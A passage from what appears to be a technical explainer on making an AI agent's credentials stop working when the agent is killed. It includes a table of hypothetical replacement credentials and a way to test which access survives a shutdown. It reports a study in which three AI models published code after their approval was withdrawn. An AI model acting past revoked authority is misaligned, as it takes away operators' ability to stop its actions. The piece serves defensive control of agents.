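The condition about queued work is easy to overlook because it depends on the service that carries out the work. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that this service check for a current approval, which expires and can be used only once, in the same step as it makes the change. Santos-Grueiro tested this with three AI models that were publishing code after their approval had been withdrawn. All 12 publications went through when the service checked only that the code and its destination had not changed, and none did when it also checked the approval.

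The same check could stop the invoice agent's payment from running at 02:00, but only if the finance director's approval ended when the agent stopped, rather than lasting until morning. The check has no effect on actions that go through another service.

The invoice company could redesign all four credentials so that killing the agent removes most of its access. The replacements in this table are hypothetical, and "killing" includes deleting the pod and preventing a restart.

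| Credential | Replacement | What an intruder could still use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ID | Pod-bound token that the secrets manager checks with the API server | Login tokens, for up to 60 minutes |
| LLM API key | Key held by a proxy that accepts requests only from this pod | Nothing |
| mTLS certificate and private key | Private key held in hardware outside the container | Nothing, if the accounting system refuses to resume old sessions |
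| Token-signing key | Separate service that signs only five-minute payment tokens | Payment tokens for up to 5 minutes, and payments already submitted |

With the original credentials, three kinds of access had no end date. Here the longest lasts 60 minutes, and the company could shorten it by using shorter-lived login tokens. The accounting system has to refuse resumed sessions because a thief could copy the session record from the agent's memory even without the private key. All four rows also depend on the intruder not controlling the host machine, the proxy or the signing service, and on the agent not having found credentials elsewhere.

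The LLM API key is the easiest to redesign because one proxy can handle every model request. The signing key is harder because the signing service has to check what each token permits. If the service signs whatever the agent submits, an intruder can request a token that lasts a year and keep using it after the agent is shut down.

Static API keys for outside services, personal access tokens and SSH keys on developers' machines rarely meet the conditions. The same is true of refresh tokens held by a vendor, such as those that attackers stole from Drift, and passwords for accounts that an agent created. The services that accept these credentials usually have no information about whether the agent's process is running, so someone has to revoke the credentials separately. A company can find out which credentials still work after an agent stops by stopping a healthy test agent and trying copies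 of the agent's credentials from another machine.
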